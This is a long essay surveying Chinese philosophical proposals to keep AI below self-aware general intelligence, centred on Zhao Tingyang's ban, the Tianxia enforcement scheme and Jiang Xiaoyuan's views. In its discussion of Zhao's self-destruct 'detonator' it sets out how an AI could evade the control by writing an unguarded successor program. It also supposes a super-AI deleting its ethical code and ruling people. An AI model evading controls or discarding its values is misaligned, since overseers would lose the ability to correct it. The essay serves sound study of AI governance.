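# Chinese proposals to keep AI below self-aware general intelligence

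## What the proposals ask for and who makes them

Since the mid-2010s, a number of Chinese philosophers and historians of science have argued that nobody should build certain kinds of artificial intelligence. They accept machines as useful as engineers can make them, in hospitals, factories or laboratories, so long as the machines remain tools. They object to a machine that can think about its own rules and replace them or, for some of these writers, to a line of research whose results nobody could later reverse. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang (赵汀阳) gave the idea its best-known form. In *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, Zhao (2019) located the danger of AI in its self-consciousness "rather than its capacity".

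"Self-consciousness" here means only that a system can think about itself, its rules and its aims, and revise them. "Self-awareness" is the less confusing English word for this.

### A cap, limited development and a pause

People who share the general worry ask for different things, which are easily confused. Zhao wants a cap, meaning a ban on building a certain kind of AI, in this case self-aware AI. Such a ban would have no end date and, by itself, would not restrict AI that falls short of self-awareness.

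Limited development means continuing research in some directions and stopping it in others. Wang Qian (王前) and Zhang Wei (张卫), in *The "Possibility" and "Oughtness" of AI Development* (2026), observe that what technology can do is not always what people ought to do with it. They want technical specialists and ethicists to assess each possible direction in advance and decide which may continue and which should stop. The assessors should consider, among other things, whether people will still be useful, whether their natural capacities will weaken, and who will bear the losses.

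In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause development of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. Zeng Yi (曾毅), who works on AI and its ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, signed it. In an interview with Shen (2023), *对话曾毅* ("A Conversation with Zeng Yi"), he said that people had begun experimenting too early and too aggressively with a technology whose risks they were not ready for. He thought a six-month pause was worthwhile but not enough.

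Suppose a company makes a program that reads chest scans and suggests a diagnosis. Under a cap at self-awareness, the company would be allowed to keep improving the program without limit. The program could outperform every radiologist, then take on blood tests, treatment plans and the rest of medicine. But the company would not be allowed to give it the ability to examine the goal its makers set, such as finding tumours early, decide that the goal is a poor one and replace it with its own.

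A board that practised limited development would ask how a program affects medicine. Wang and Zhang regard AI-assisted diagnosis as necessary, but they add that a doctor still needs to grasp the whole case intuitively and talk with the patient, and that diagnosis suffers without such talk. A board with their priorities could approve a program that reads scans and reject one designed to eliminate consultations, even if neither was self-aware.

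During a pause, the hospital would keep the program it already has. The company would delay training a stronger successor, but once the pause ended it could resume and build whatever it liked, including a self-aware diagnostician. The 2023 letter would probably not have applied to a simple scan reader, since it concerned only systems more powerful than GPT-4.

Other measures govern how people use AI but don't limit what they may build. A hospital rule that a doctor must sign every diagnosis is one example. Another is Zeng's own maxim that AI may assist human decisions but not replace them, because a program cannot bear responsibility.

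The reasons for the demands also differ. Zeng signed the letter although he believed that the large models of 2023 had no concept of "I", and so could not tell themselves from others or empathize with anyone. He worried about false information and about how quickly a potential risk could become real, in his estimate a few weeks. Wang and Zhang go further and say that people who fear an AI with its own will ruling over humanity have deified it because they do not understand how it works. A person can therefore want AI to be slower or narrower and still think the self-aware machine is a fantasy. Someone can also support Zhao's cap without opposing rapid progress in medical AI.

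### Capability, generality, self-awareness and felt experience

Whether a cap makes sense depends on where it sits, and there are four properties at which someone might put it.

Capability is how well a system does a given task. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, was highly capable at Go but could do nothing else. Wei Hui (危辉), a computer scientist at Fudan University, explained why in a public lecture in Shanghai in July 2017, printed in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (2017). A Go board is small and regular, the rules are exact, and a great many past games are available in a uniform format. Other problems may have none of these features, so a method that wins at Go may fail on them.

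A general AI, or AGI, could do most intellectual tasks, such as drafting contracts and planning experiments, at about human level. It might do all this without asking whether its instructions were good. A self-aware AI would at least question them. In Zhao's version, it could also act on its answer, since it reflects on its own workings and can "remake its system with new rules".

Felt experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be the system, is a separate property. In the popular essay *人工意识* ("Artificial Consciousness"), Lin (2025), a professor at Peking University, distinguishes a person's awareness that "I am thinking" from the sourness of a lemon, which no physical description fully conveys. Even awareness that one is thinking falls well short of what Zhao has in mind, which is the ability to revise the rules by which one thinks. That ability and felt experience can each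 exist without the other, since a mouse presumably feels pain but cannot question its aims, while a machine might rewrite its aims without feeling anything.

A cap on one property therefore does not cap the others. A cap on capability, set at the level of the best human, would have ruled out AlphaGo, while a cap on generality would allow AlphaGo but rule out the all-round assistant. A cap at self-awareness would allow both. It would also allow a machine that suffers, as long as the machine could not revise its own rules. Advocates of this cap have to explain how anyone could recognise a system that revises its aims, but they don't have to explain what experience is.

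These distinctions are conceptual, and things that differ in concept may still occur together. *Superintelligence development*, a Macau Post Daily comment piece that favours going slowly, describes superintelligence as intelligence beyond the human in every respect and adds, "This means it would develop autonomous consciousness". If enough capability does bring self-awareness, a ban on self-awareness also limits capability, and the promise that AI may become useful without limit cannot be kept.

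Several Chinese scholars reject the inference, or at least do not accept it without argument. Jiang Yi (江怡) (2019) argues that philosophers and scientists must first separate intelligence from consciousness, because otherwise it is unclear what they mean when they ask whether AI is self-conscious. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, Yang Qingfeng (杨庆峰) of Fudan University (2025) criticizes the "continuity thesis" about AI, which treats narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence as stages of a single development in which a tool simply becomes a better tool. Yang finds breaks in this development, one where the tool becomes an agent and another in what kind of being it is. These breaks give some support to those who want a cap, since they need a place to set it. But Yang compares the whole development to a rock that has cracked without splitting apart, so the breaks do not provide the clear boundary that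 a legal prohibition would need.

### The authors and their institutions

Zhao works at the Institute of Philosophy of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the state's research body for the humanities and social sciences. He became known for a theory of world political order and turned to AI later. Jeffrey Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford, presented one of Zhao's essays to English readers in a newsletter issue titled *The Bostrom of China?*. The title refers to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had made the dangers of superintelligent machines a subject of general debate.

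Liu Yidong (刘益东) and Wang Yanyu (王彦雨), two historians at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute for the History of Natural Sciences, worked on an institute project about the social risks of science and technology. In August 2020 both published papers in the same issue of the *Journal of Engineering Studies*. Liu (2020), in *科技重大风险与人类安全危机* ("Major Technological Risks and the Crisis of Human Security"), argued that all the safeguards against the worst technologies had serious gaps. Liu is concerned with what he calls ruinous knowledge (致毁知识), which makes large-scale destruction possible and which nobody can withdraw once it exists. Wang (2020), in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on the Risks of AI"), applied the argument to AI and expected ethical codes and company self-regulation to fail.

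Most of the others hold posts in university departments for the history of science or the philosophy of technology. Jiang Xiaoyuan (江晓原), a historian of science, is at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Wang Qian and Zhang Wei teach philosophy at Dalian University of Technology. Liu Xiaoting (刘孝廷), who contributed to the same 2020 issue, is at Beijing Normal University. In *风险本质与发展转型* ("The Nature of Risk and the Transformation of Development", 2020), Liu argues that major technological risk is a symptom of a crisis in civilisation as a whole. The circle is small, and Zhao's 2019 paper, Jiang Yi's reflections on consciousness and Wang and Zhang's case for halting some directions all appeared in the same journal, the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*.

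These proposals also do not represent Chinese philosophy at large. The Berggruen Institute, an American foundation with a centre in Beijing, held a series of discussions between philosophers and AI scientists from late 2017. The Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom* lists the seventeen contributors to the resulting book, published in March 2020. Zhao's chapter title describes unlimited technical progress as perhaps a gamble that deserves no trust, while Zeng, three years before he signed the letter, wrote about a harmonious society of humans and AI. The book's editor, Song Bing (宋冰), reports less alarm in China than in the West. Song's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* says that many Chinese philosophers are unconvinced that machines will ever exceed human intelligence, and that some Confucians and Daoists are ready to count AI among their companions. She also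 says that many want respect for natural ways of life to guide AI and sometimes to suppress it. The idea of restraint is therefore fairly common, but Zhao differs in calling for an absolute prohibition.

### The quarrel over faith in science

The dispute that the historians brought to AI was already fifteen years old. Wu Guosheng (吴国盛), then at Peking University, had started much of it, and he recounts it in *Science Communication in Contemporary China* (Wu 2016). From the 1950s, a quasi-official association of scientists and engineers carried out the "popularisation of science" (科普) as a task of the state. Wu criticises this work as nationalistic, concerned only with what is useful, and scientistic. By scientism he means the belief that science can solve every problem, often held by people who know little science.

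In 2000 Wu proposed replacing popularisation with "science communication", a two-way exchange between scientists and the public. Peking University opened a centre for it in June 2001. Its members included Jiang Xiaoyuan, Liu Huajie (刘华杰) of Peking University, Liu Bing (刘兵) of Tsinghua University and Tian Song (田松) of Beijing Normal University. Wu calls the group the critical school. It is also called "science culture" (科学文化), a phrase from the title of a meeting the centre held outside Beijing in September 2003. After the meeting Wu wrote that the public should help decide science policy.

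The replies were sharp, and some were political. Some people argued that a country whose science was still backward needed more scientism, a view Xiao (2002) had already recorded in *On Scientism and Anti-Scientism*. Liu Huajie had written that traditional popularisation took the government's standpoint, while science communication took the citizen's. A veteran of the popular science writers' association asked in return whether China's government was not the people's government. The head of a research institute at Xinhua, the state news agency, accused Wu of denying the Party's leading role in journalism. The critics' vocabulary nevertheless caught on, and in 2013 the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a bureau of science communication.

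None of this was about AI, but it bears on AI through an argument Liu Huajie made in 2010. A colleague had called science an instrument without values and said that only its users are to blame for its results. Liu replied in *科学不是人* ("Science Is Not Human") that science and people are inseparable and that anyone who tries to separate them has a motive for doing so. On the colleague's view, the state need only watch what people do with a discovery, while Liu Huajie's view allows one to ask whether the research should be done at all. Jiang Xiaoyuan later asked that question about AI. Liu Yidong and Wang Yanyu are not on Wu's list of the critical school, but Wang counts among his difficulties the notion that innovation has no forbidden zones, which the school also opposes.

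The critics' denial that science is a neutral tool is compatible with the cap advocates' wish to keep AI a tool, because the two groups use the word in different senses. A diagnostic program may have no aims of its own, which makes it a tool in Zhao's sense, and still be shaped throughout by the choices of those who paid for it.

### From AlphaGo to ChatGPT

AlphaGo drew public attention to these arguments. It beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's best player, Ke Jie (柯洁), by three games to none in May 2017. Two months later Zhu (2017), in *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* ("Will AI Threaten Humanity? Two Poles of Opinion"), described a public divided over whether people should develop AI at all. Several of the Chinese scientists in Zhu's report were unimpressed by AlphaGo. Deng Zhidong (邓志东) of Tsinghua University said it had learned from tens of millions of games and that its victories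 were no evidence of a machine wiser than people. Wenhui Bao printed audience questions from the Shanghai lecture that same July, which ranged from a solar-panel workshop where robot arms had cut the staff from more than 300 to 80, to whether a human mind could live forever inside a machine. Jiang Xiaoyuan, who was on the panel, thought conscious machines might count as progress but would more probably bring risks nobody could estimate.

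The second wave followed the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Zhao (2027), in *The Future of Bi-Subjectivities When AI Speaks Its Mind*, the English edition of his essays on AI, places six essays under "Before ChatGPT" and three under "The ChatGPT Era". Writers in the first wave had reasoned from a board game to a machine that did not exist. After 2022, writers could point to a product in daily use and to how governments and companies had responded to it. Liu Yidong (2024), in *Bottom-line Thinking and Reconsideration of Science and Technology*, took the sudden growth of AI and the feeble response to it as evidence for what he had written in 2020 about failing safeguards.

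## Zhao Tingyang's proposal to prohibit AI that can reflect on itself

Zhao made his fullest case for a ban in his chapter for the Berggruen volume, which came out in English in 2021. The chapter takes in Petrarch, financial derivatives and the Monkey King, but its argument about AI is short. Zhao's target is what he calls super-AI, meaning AI that is both far more capable than people and self-aware. He argues roughly as follows:

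1. The danger of an AI lies in its self-awareness and not in its abilities.
2. People can control any machine that lacks self-awareness, however powerful it becomes.
3. Better technology does not by itself make a machine self-aware, so somebody would have to build self-awareness in.
4. A super-AI would rule over people and deprive them of control over their own future, even if it treated them kindly.
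5. People must not develop a technology that could destroy the species or its civilisation.
6. They must therefore not develop super-AI, though they may make other AI as powerful as they like.

### Self-awareness as the source of danger

Zhao sees nothing new in a program that outperforms people at Go, driving or diagnosis, because every machine outperforms people at its own job. Even a robot that could do many jobs would only be a new source of labour. He considers humans the most dangerous intelligent creatures on earth, because a being that can reflect and choose freely can think of any evil and then do it. Only a creature with the same freedom and more power could be more dangerous. He compares this with the creation myth, in which God could safely give humans free will because his omnipotence kept him above them whatever they did with it. People who built a super-AI would have no such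 protection, because it would be stronger than they are.

Zhao's argument shows at most that self-aware machines would be dangerous, not that other machines are safe. People lose control of things that have no will, such as a forest fire or a trading program that sells faster than its owners can react. A missile that picks its own targets need not be self-aware either. Zhao himself once ranked the dangers differently, saying at a Peking University workshop in December 2017 that the most dangerous threat from AI was its use as a weapon, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Peking University and the China Center Workshop*.

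Zhao says in the chapter that the danger comes from technology's social and political consequences, not from technology itself. For example, a small class might keep life extension and enhanced intelligence to itself, and wars over these goods might destroy humanity before any super-AI could. He therefore accepts that AI without self-awareness can contribute to a catastrophe, but he denies that such an AI could be the enemy. On this reading, saying that people can control it means that it has no will of its own to oppose theirs, and a great deal of harm could still result.

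### Technical and existential upgrades

Zhao's claim that somebody would have to build self-awareness in depends on a distinction between technical upgrades, which make a being better at what it already does, and existential upgrades (存在的升级), which turn it into a higher kind of being. Zhao points out that many viruses, fish and reptiles have evolved to near perfection in what they do without becoming a higher kind of being, and he expects the same of computers. Yang also uses the phrase "existential upgrade" for one of the breaks he finds in the development of AI.

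Zhao also makes an argument about computers from mathematical logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. He gave every formula a number, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about the system's own proofs. One such statement amounts to "this statement has no proof". In Zhao's account, arithmetic would have gone on yielding theorems forever without reflecting on itself if Gödel had not forced it to. Zhao argues that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, likewise only follows the rules that people gave it, and that no algorithm, however strong, will replace those rules on its own.

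The analogy with Gödel can be used against Zhao, because Gödel's self-referring statement contains only the ordinary symbols for numbers, addition, multiplication and logic. It could be written in arithmetic before anyone found it, and every formal system above a fairly modest level of strength has one like it. If this applies to machines at all, it suggests that any sufficiently powerful machine already has the means of self-reference, which is the opposite of what Zhao wants. His claim that a program cannot change its rules is also not quite true, since programmers have written programs that rewrite their own code for as long as computers have kept programs in memory. Zhao can reply that such a program rewrites itself by a further rule, which stays fixed. But then he needs a reason to think that people who change their minds are not also following some deeper rule they never chose. He has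 no such reason, and he says himself that human consciousness is still a mystery.

A sentence that refers to itself is very different from an agent that reconsiders its aims, so the logic of self-reference does not settle whether a machine could become such an agent.

### Shengsheng as a limit on technology

Zhao takes his moral premise from the *Book of Changes* (易经), an ancient Chinese divination manual later read as philosophy. He makes its term shengsheng (生生), which means something like life that keeps producing life, a standard of rationality. He distinguishes epistemological reason, which is used to find what is true and technically feasible, from ontological reason, which is used to find what lets life go on. In his view people need both, but no project may violate the requirement that life go on, even if it is feasible.

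He connects this with an old word for making, zuo (作), which early texts use for great inventions such as nets, ploughs, boats, markets, writing and the calendar. Scholars usually read the oldest form of the character as a picture of someone making a collar. Zhao prefers to see a foot pressing a plough into the ground, because farming makes things grow and so makes a future. He argues that all the ancient inventions served survival, as did most modern ones until 1945, when people acquired a weapon that could destroy humanity. Since then, in his view, some kinds of making have become gambling. He compares them to modern finance, in which people trade on a future that nobody guarantees, except that the losses from a failed bet on AI or gene editing could not be recovered.

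Zhao forbids technology capable of destroying the species or civilisation, but does not specify how likely that destruction must be. If any chance counts, the rule covers nuclear reactors and much of microbiology. If only a serious chance counts, somebody has to estimate it, and Zhao holds that people cannot even predict which risks would prove intolerable. Shengsheng, the demand that life should go on, may also favour developing a technology, since a society that refused it might lack it when an epidemic came. The principle does not automatically treat the risks of acting as more important than the risks of not acting.

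Zhao would probably say that super-AI is not a borderline case. Here the word "civilisation" matters more than "species". Suppose the super-AI is a benevolent guardian that feeds everyone and prevents all wars. People would survive, but they would have created their own ruler, and Zhao asks what reason they could have had for doing so. They would no longer decide what happens, and their lives would lose the worth that came from deciding. Readers who think a well-governed life is good enough will not accept this step, and the *Book of Changes* contains no argument that would oblige them to.

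### The four safety conditions

Zhao then lists four minimum conditions for people and super-AI to coexist. The list is odd because the last condition forbids what the others are supposed to make safe. It makes more sense as a series of fallbacks, each meant to apply if the one before it fails.

Zhao begins with energy, arguing that people and AI must not compete for the means of survival. Both would therefore need an almost unlimited supply, from highly efficient solar power or nuclear fusion. This would remove one motive for conflict. But Zhao says elsewhere in the chapter that some goods, such as power and status, are worth having only because others lack them. Abundant energy would not produce more of these, so people and AI could still come into conflict over who gives the orders.

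Next, Zhao says people must keep technical control of the machine. He imagines a self-destruct program that goes off if the AI tries to modify or delete any of its programming, including the self-destruct program itself. He calls it the "Gödelian Program Detonator" because he believes Gödel found an irreparable gap in every system, so even an AI that can reflect on itself could not disarm it. Gödel proved that some systems contain statements they cannot prove, which does not imply that an AI contains code it cannot delete. An AI could also get around the detonator more simply, by leaving its own program untouched and writing a new one elsewhere that lacks the self-destruct program. To prevent this, the detonator would have to recognise any program that amounted to a successor, and mathematicians have known since the 1950s that no general procedure can determine how every program will behave.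 The detonator would also have to distinguish tampering from learning, because a machine that learns changes itself all the time.

Zhao himself raises problems with the detonator. He calls it a philosopher's fancy that scientists would have to realise, and with his third condition he in effect concedes that it might fail, because an AI able to reflect on itself might find an unforeseen way to crack human programming. He adds that even a working detonator could be dangerous. A super-AI might go mad, as people sometimes do, and use the detonator to destroy itself. If everyone by then depended on it for food, power and medicine, civilisation would go back to the pre-modern age.

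Zhao concludes that the only sure method is to prohibit the development of an all-powerful AI capable of self-reflection. For humans to keep control, he says, AI "must possess flawed intelligence".

The flaw Zhao wants AI to have is an inability to judge and replace its own rules. He does not want it to be stupid or to make mistakes. A program that reads chest scans could outperform every radiologist and still have this flaw. Only people could then question whether its goal was a good one, which would keep them in charge.

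### Why good values would not help

Zhao thinks that giving AI human values is the worst thing people worried about powerful AI could do, though many of them hope it would make AI want what is good for people. He had already written in the 2019 paper that AI would be most dangerous if it could learn human desires, emotions and values, because all hostility grows out of them. Bertrand (2026), in *What’s left for us after AI?*, quotes him as saying that the attempt to make AI share human values "may very well be a suicidal mistake".

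In the chapter he gives three reasons. First, people disagree about values, so an AI that learned one set would oppose or despise everyone who held another. Second, an AI with convictions and feelings of its own would add a very strong new party to people's existing quarrels. Third, a super-AI would not keep the values. A code of ethics written by humans for the benefit of humans would only restrict its freedom, so the super-AI would delete the code as a person deletes a computer virus. Zhao cites Xunzi (荀子), a Confucian of the third century BC, for the view that ethics is fundamentally a reasonable way of dividing things up among greedy people. On that view, a super-AI would have no use for ethics because it could take what it wanted without striking a bargain.

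If a super-AI does appear, Zhao hopes that it will want nothing. He compares such a mind to the Buddha nature and to the state described by a line in the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*, "I have lost myself" (吾丧我), in which the lost self is made up of preferences and prejudices. He also cites the novel *Journey to the West*, in which the gods cannot defeat the Monkey King. They shut him under a mountain but still fear him, and he stops being a threat only when he becomes a Buddha. Zhao concludes from this story that it would be reckless to create such a being in the first place.

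Zhao's reasons conflict. He predicts that a self-aware AI would delete its ethical code in order to be free, which assumes that it already has an interest of its own and would put that interest first. If self-awareness brings interests with it, the hope for a self-aware mind without desires is empty. If it does not, the AI has no motive to delete anything, and Zhao loses his reason for thinking that implanted values would not last. People who work on giving AI good values would also say that he leaves out the case they care about, an AI that wants to keep its values because they are its own, just as a decent person would refuse a pill that made him stop caring about his children. Zhao treats ethics throughout as an external restraint, and his prediction is plausible enough for an AI whose ethics are only that.

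Zhao's point about disagreement is harder to dismiss. Anyone who gives values to a machine used worldwide must choose whose values to give it, and if the machine acted firmly on them, people who disagreed would oppose it from the start.

### Who would enforce the ban

Zhao does not expect a philosopher's appeal to stop companies or governments. He says ethics can do very little where money, technology and political power work together. The deeper problem is that choices that are rational for each party can produce a result that is irrational for all of them. He gives no figures, but a game between two countries illustrates this.

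Suppose each country would lose 100 points in a disaster with super-AI, and each project to build one adds five percentage points to the chance of such a disaster. Each country then loses 5 points on average for every project, whichever country runs it. A country that builds alone gains 12 points in wealth and power, while the other falls behind and loses 8. If both build, neither gains an advantage and only the danger remains. Each cell of the table gives country A's result first, then country B's.

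| | B does not build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not build** | 0, 0 | −13, 7 |
| **A builds** | 7, −13 | −10, −10 |

If B does not build, A gets 7 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A gets −10 by building and −13 by holding back. A does better by building in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both build and get −10, though both would get 0 if neither built. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Zhao concludes that no existing form of public choice, including democracy, can turn individual rationality into collective rationality, and that the world needs a new political order with a constitution. He calls this order the Tianxia system (天下体系), after the old Chinese term for "all under heaven", and had already proposed it at the 2017 workshop as a power that would restrain high-risk actions. The system has three principles.

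"Global internalisation" makes the whole world one political unit, so a loss to any country is a loss within that unit. Its government would add up the two numbers in each cell. The totals are 0 if neither country builds, −6 if one does and −20 if both do, so the government would forbid building.

Under "relational rationality", each party puts reducing the harm they do one another ahead of its own gain. A country that reasoned this way would not build AI that can reflect on itself even if the other country did, because a second project would lower the joint result from −6 to −20. It would end up with −13, which is 3 points worse than if it had also built, so the principle protects people only when everybody follows it.

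Zhao's standard of "Confucian improvement" counts a change as progress only if it makes everyone better off. Pareto improvement, the usual standard in economics, is weaker because it requires only that some people gain and nobody loses. If A grew richer while B stayed at 0, the change would meet the Pareto standard but not Zhao's.

None of these principles rules out super-AI. Suppose the two countries built one together and each gained 8 points from it, or 3 after subtracting the risk. Everyone would be better off, so the project would count as a Confucian improvement, and a world government that added up the points would approve it. The Tianxia system could stop a race to build super-AI, but to stop super-AI itself, the world government would also have to accept shengsheng as a limit that no expected gain can outweigh.

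The example also depends on an assumption about how large the danger is. If each project adds twenty percentage points to the chance of disaster and everything else stays the same, a country that builds alone now ends at −8, against 0 if it holds back. If the other country is already building, it ends at −40 by joining in and at −28 by staying out. Holding back is better in both cases, so neither country needs a world government to make it do so. A government that agreed with Zhao about super-AI would therefore choose not to build it out of self-interest. A race requires governments that think the risk is small, or that trust themselves to stop just short of super-AI. It may also require companies that collect most of the gain and bear little of the loss, which perhaps better describes what Zhao fears when he writes about capital. Much of the disagreement with governments is about facts,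 which a new constitution would not settle.

Zhao's proposal could also create a danger he warns about in the same chapter, that a ruling group might hoard power by controlling technology and permanently shut everyone else out. A world authority that can inspect and close any laboratory would be very well placed to do that. Zhao relies on the three principles to prevent such abuse, but someone would have to enforce them, and people under a single world government could not move to a country outside its control.

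### How the proposal changed

Zhao did not begin by proposing a ban. In 2017 he asked whether people need AI to work for them or to think for them, and he spoke of new boundaries and perhaps a worldwide agreement, chiefly with weapons in mind. The long essay that Ding introduced to English readers in 2018 separates super-AI from four nearer worries, which are self-driving cars, unemployment, estrangement between people, and weapons. Ding's summary gives boundless energy, a self-destruct device and a new politics on the Tianxia model as safety conditions. It mentions no prohibition, but it introduces the three conditions with the word "including", so there may have been others. The summary is therefore only weak evidence that Zhao had not yet thought of a ban.

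In the 2019 paper, Zhao shifted the focus of his argument to self-awareness. He added a warning sign, which was an AI inventing its own general-purpose language as rich as a human one. Natural languages can describe themselves, as dictionaries and grammar books show, so a machine with such a language could restate its own rules in it and then change them. The Berggruen chapter adds the prohibition to the list of conditions, along with an admission that no program is foolproof. These replace the new politics, which becomes the means of enforcing the conditions.

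Zhao's 2022 book, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence* (人工智能的神话或悲歌), discusses the same ideas in ten short chapters, the second of which is about safety. Zhou's review, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, identifies two proposals in the book, self-destruct mechanisms and a Tianxia system able to restrict high-risk behaviour, but does not mention a ban. Zhou may have had little space and picked what seemed most original. Still, it is telling that a sympathetic reviewer left out the ban, which Zhao had called the only sure method, but included self-destruct mechanisms, which he had called a fancy.

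In 2026 Zhao revised the book under a new main title, *When AI Thinks Independently* (当AI独立思想), and discussed it with the newspaper *Guangming Daily*. The interview appeared in October on the Chinese army's news site, 中国军网, as *未来，AI能否获得主体性进而真正超过人类？* ("Can AI Become a Subject and Truly Surpass Humans?"). Zhao said that large language models had surprised him. Philosophers, he said, had underrated how far one can get by experience alone, because human beings have so little of it and calculate so slowly. He credits AI's progress to three old mathematical ideas: Kolmogorov's measure of how briefly something can be described, Markov's method of predicting the next state from the present one, and Bayes's rule for correcting a guess using evidence. According to a Chinese proverb, people gain one piece of wisdom each time they fall into a ditch, and Zhao says AI can fall a hundred million times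 in a day.

None of this changed where Zhao draws the line. He still defines the "singularity", the point after which human affairs would no longer continue as before, as the moment when a machine can reflect on its own thinking, and no amount of computing power counts as reaching it. But he now thinks that AI will probably not exterminate people, and he attributes the fear of it to an old dread of devils and monsters. A super-AI without humans, he argues, would lose its richest source of ideas and be bored to death. He worries instead that people could lose their future, in the sense that nothing important would depend on them any more. His case against super-AI therefore no longer rests on the survival of the species, but on the claim that life under a superior mind is not worth choosing, which was always the more disputable part of his argument.

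Zhao also changed where he would cap AI. In the chapter, he considered a robot that could do every kind of work harmless. In 2026 he says that the best arrangement would be to leave AI's creativity and self-reflection undeveloped and to have no general AI, only specialised systems for mathematics, programming or engineering. The difference is partly one of definition. By general AI he now means a system that commands and coordinates all the special abilities, which he thinks would require a large language model, a model of the physical world and a "consciousness model" together. Still, the diagnostic program that was free to take on the whole of medicine under the old cap might have to stop under the new one, long before it questioned anything. He offers the new arrangement as a guess about the best form of cooperation between humans and AI, which is milder language than he used for the ban.

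### Whether the ban follows

If Zhao is right that machines cannot become self-aware unaided, no laboratory could create a self-aware AI by accident. No laboratory could do so on purpose either, since, as he says himself, nobody understands human consciousness well enough to copy it. A ban would therefore have nothing to prevent until somebody learned how. It could still be useful, because it is easier to forbid something before anyone has invested in it, and Zhao thinks people will certainly want to try. In his account, modern people believe that they may make themselves into whatever they like, free of God, nature and history, and that belief leads easily to trying to make minds. But on these premises there is no emergency, and ordinary work on AI could continue undisturbed.

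Zhao's claim that technical progress never amounts to an existential upgrade does little to support the prohibition, though it does support allowing developers to keep improving everything else. If he is wrong, and self-awareness can arise as a by-product of making machines more capable, the ban becomes urgent, but it then has to limit ability or generality as well.

Zhao writes that it is more reasonable to suppose that a computer would not become self-aware by itself, but that the matter is still in doubt. That degree of confidence would be enough for most arguments, but his also contains a rule against gambling with civilisation. Anyone who accepts the rule, and sees some chance that ever stronger machines will become self-aware by themselves, should want to keep AI well below that threshold. Zhao does not say that this is why he came to reject general AI as well, but his premises lead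 to that conclusion.

Developments since the chapter have strengthened the doubt. Zhao pictured scientists implanting a capacity in a machine. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that people grow modern AI more than they design it, according to 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) ("OpenAI's Chief Scientist Sounds the Alarm"). Engineers train a network on text using computing power, and it develops abilities that they cannot explain line by line. Pachocki also recalled that the great advances had come mostly from adding computing power rather than from the new theory of the mind that many people had thought necessary. This does not prove that self-awareness will emerge in the same way, but it does mean that the fact that nobody built it in is poor evidence that a system lacks it.

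Zhao told *Guangming Daily* that future AI with a model of the physical world would learn about things directly, whereas today's language models learn only how words go together. He said such AI would very probably invent its own language to describe its experience. That language might fall short of the all-purpose one he warned of in 2019, but he expects it to come from work that engineers will do for ordinary reasons, such as keeping robots from colliding with objects, and not from any attempt to create a self.

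### A ban that waits for a world government

Zhao's ban, as he presents it in the chapter, is addressed to a world government, which does not exist. Read strictly, it is a proposed constitutional rule rather than a policy addressed to any existing body. Zhao recognizes this gap and calls for people to demand the new politics urgently, but no one has a plausible date for the Tianxia system, while companies already have release schedules for AI.

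Zhao overstates the failure of existing politics. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, sovereign governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside the agreement, and it worked. In the two-country game, a treaty needs only a penalty larger than the 7 points a country would gain by building the AI, or larger than 14 if the country has an even chance of escaping notice. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a less encouraging precedent. It had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Chemists can measure ozone-destroying gases in the air, but it is much less clear whether anyone could detect self-awareness in a machine, so countries might secretly violate a treaty against it as the Soviet Union did.

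A single country could also act alone by forbidding its own laboratories to try to build a machine that revises its own aims. If its rival went ahead, the country would lose 3 points under the lower estimate of the danger, but under the higher one it would be better off than if it had joined in. Zhao ought to accept the higher estimate, since his own view of super-AI gives every government a reason to adopt such a ban. But he doesn't discuss this possibility in the chapter and goes straight to the global constitution.

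How much people would give up under such a law depends on which of Zhao's proposed limits on AI it adopted. Zhao said in the 2026 interview that nobody can hold back a technology that saves people effort or gives them pleasure. A ban on self-aware AI might still hold, since a machine that may refuse orders saves no more work than one that follows them, but a ban on general AI would deprive people of the machine that saves the most work.

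## Jiang Xiaoyuan's call to stop dangerous technology at the source

Jiang Xiaoyuan argues against AI without relying on a theory of the mind. Zhao would let engineers improve machines indefinitely, provided the machines never question their aims. Jiang thinks ordinary machines could wreck a society by putting most of its people out of work, and he doubts anyone would notice in time if a machine began to act independently. At a public debate in Shanghai on 8 July 2017, he said that people must stop some technologies at the source, before there is anything to control. Later in the same debate, he conceded that China now had no choice but to develop AI.

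### Unemployment first, loss of control later

AI researchers usually answer questions about jobs by saying that a new technology destroys old jobs and creates new ones. In a discussion that Wenhui Bao printed on 18 July, Jiang said the same researchers also predict that AI will be able to do more than 90 per cent of all jobs. He asked whether that 90 per cent included the new jobs.

Both predictions could be true, because a forecast about today's jobs does not cover jobs that nobody has invented yet. Two centuries ago most people worked on the land. Machines took over nearly all of that work, and the farmers' descendants found new kinds of jobs. But farm machines could not learn those jobs. If AI can learn a new job as quickly as a person can, it will take the new jobs too. Jiang's question is therefore a good one to ask about general AI, but it is weaker for a robot arm.

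Jiang went from mass unemployment to irreversible social instability, and then to AI destroying humanity, without explaining the steps. He supplied part of the reasoning in his reply to the manager from the solar-panel company, and Wenhui Bao printed the exchange the next day. He said that people without work might live comfortably or become creative, but they would also have unlimited time to build up grievances, and neither existing institutions nor morals were ready for a society in which most people did not work. This explains the instability, but not how it would lead to AI destroying humanity.

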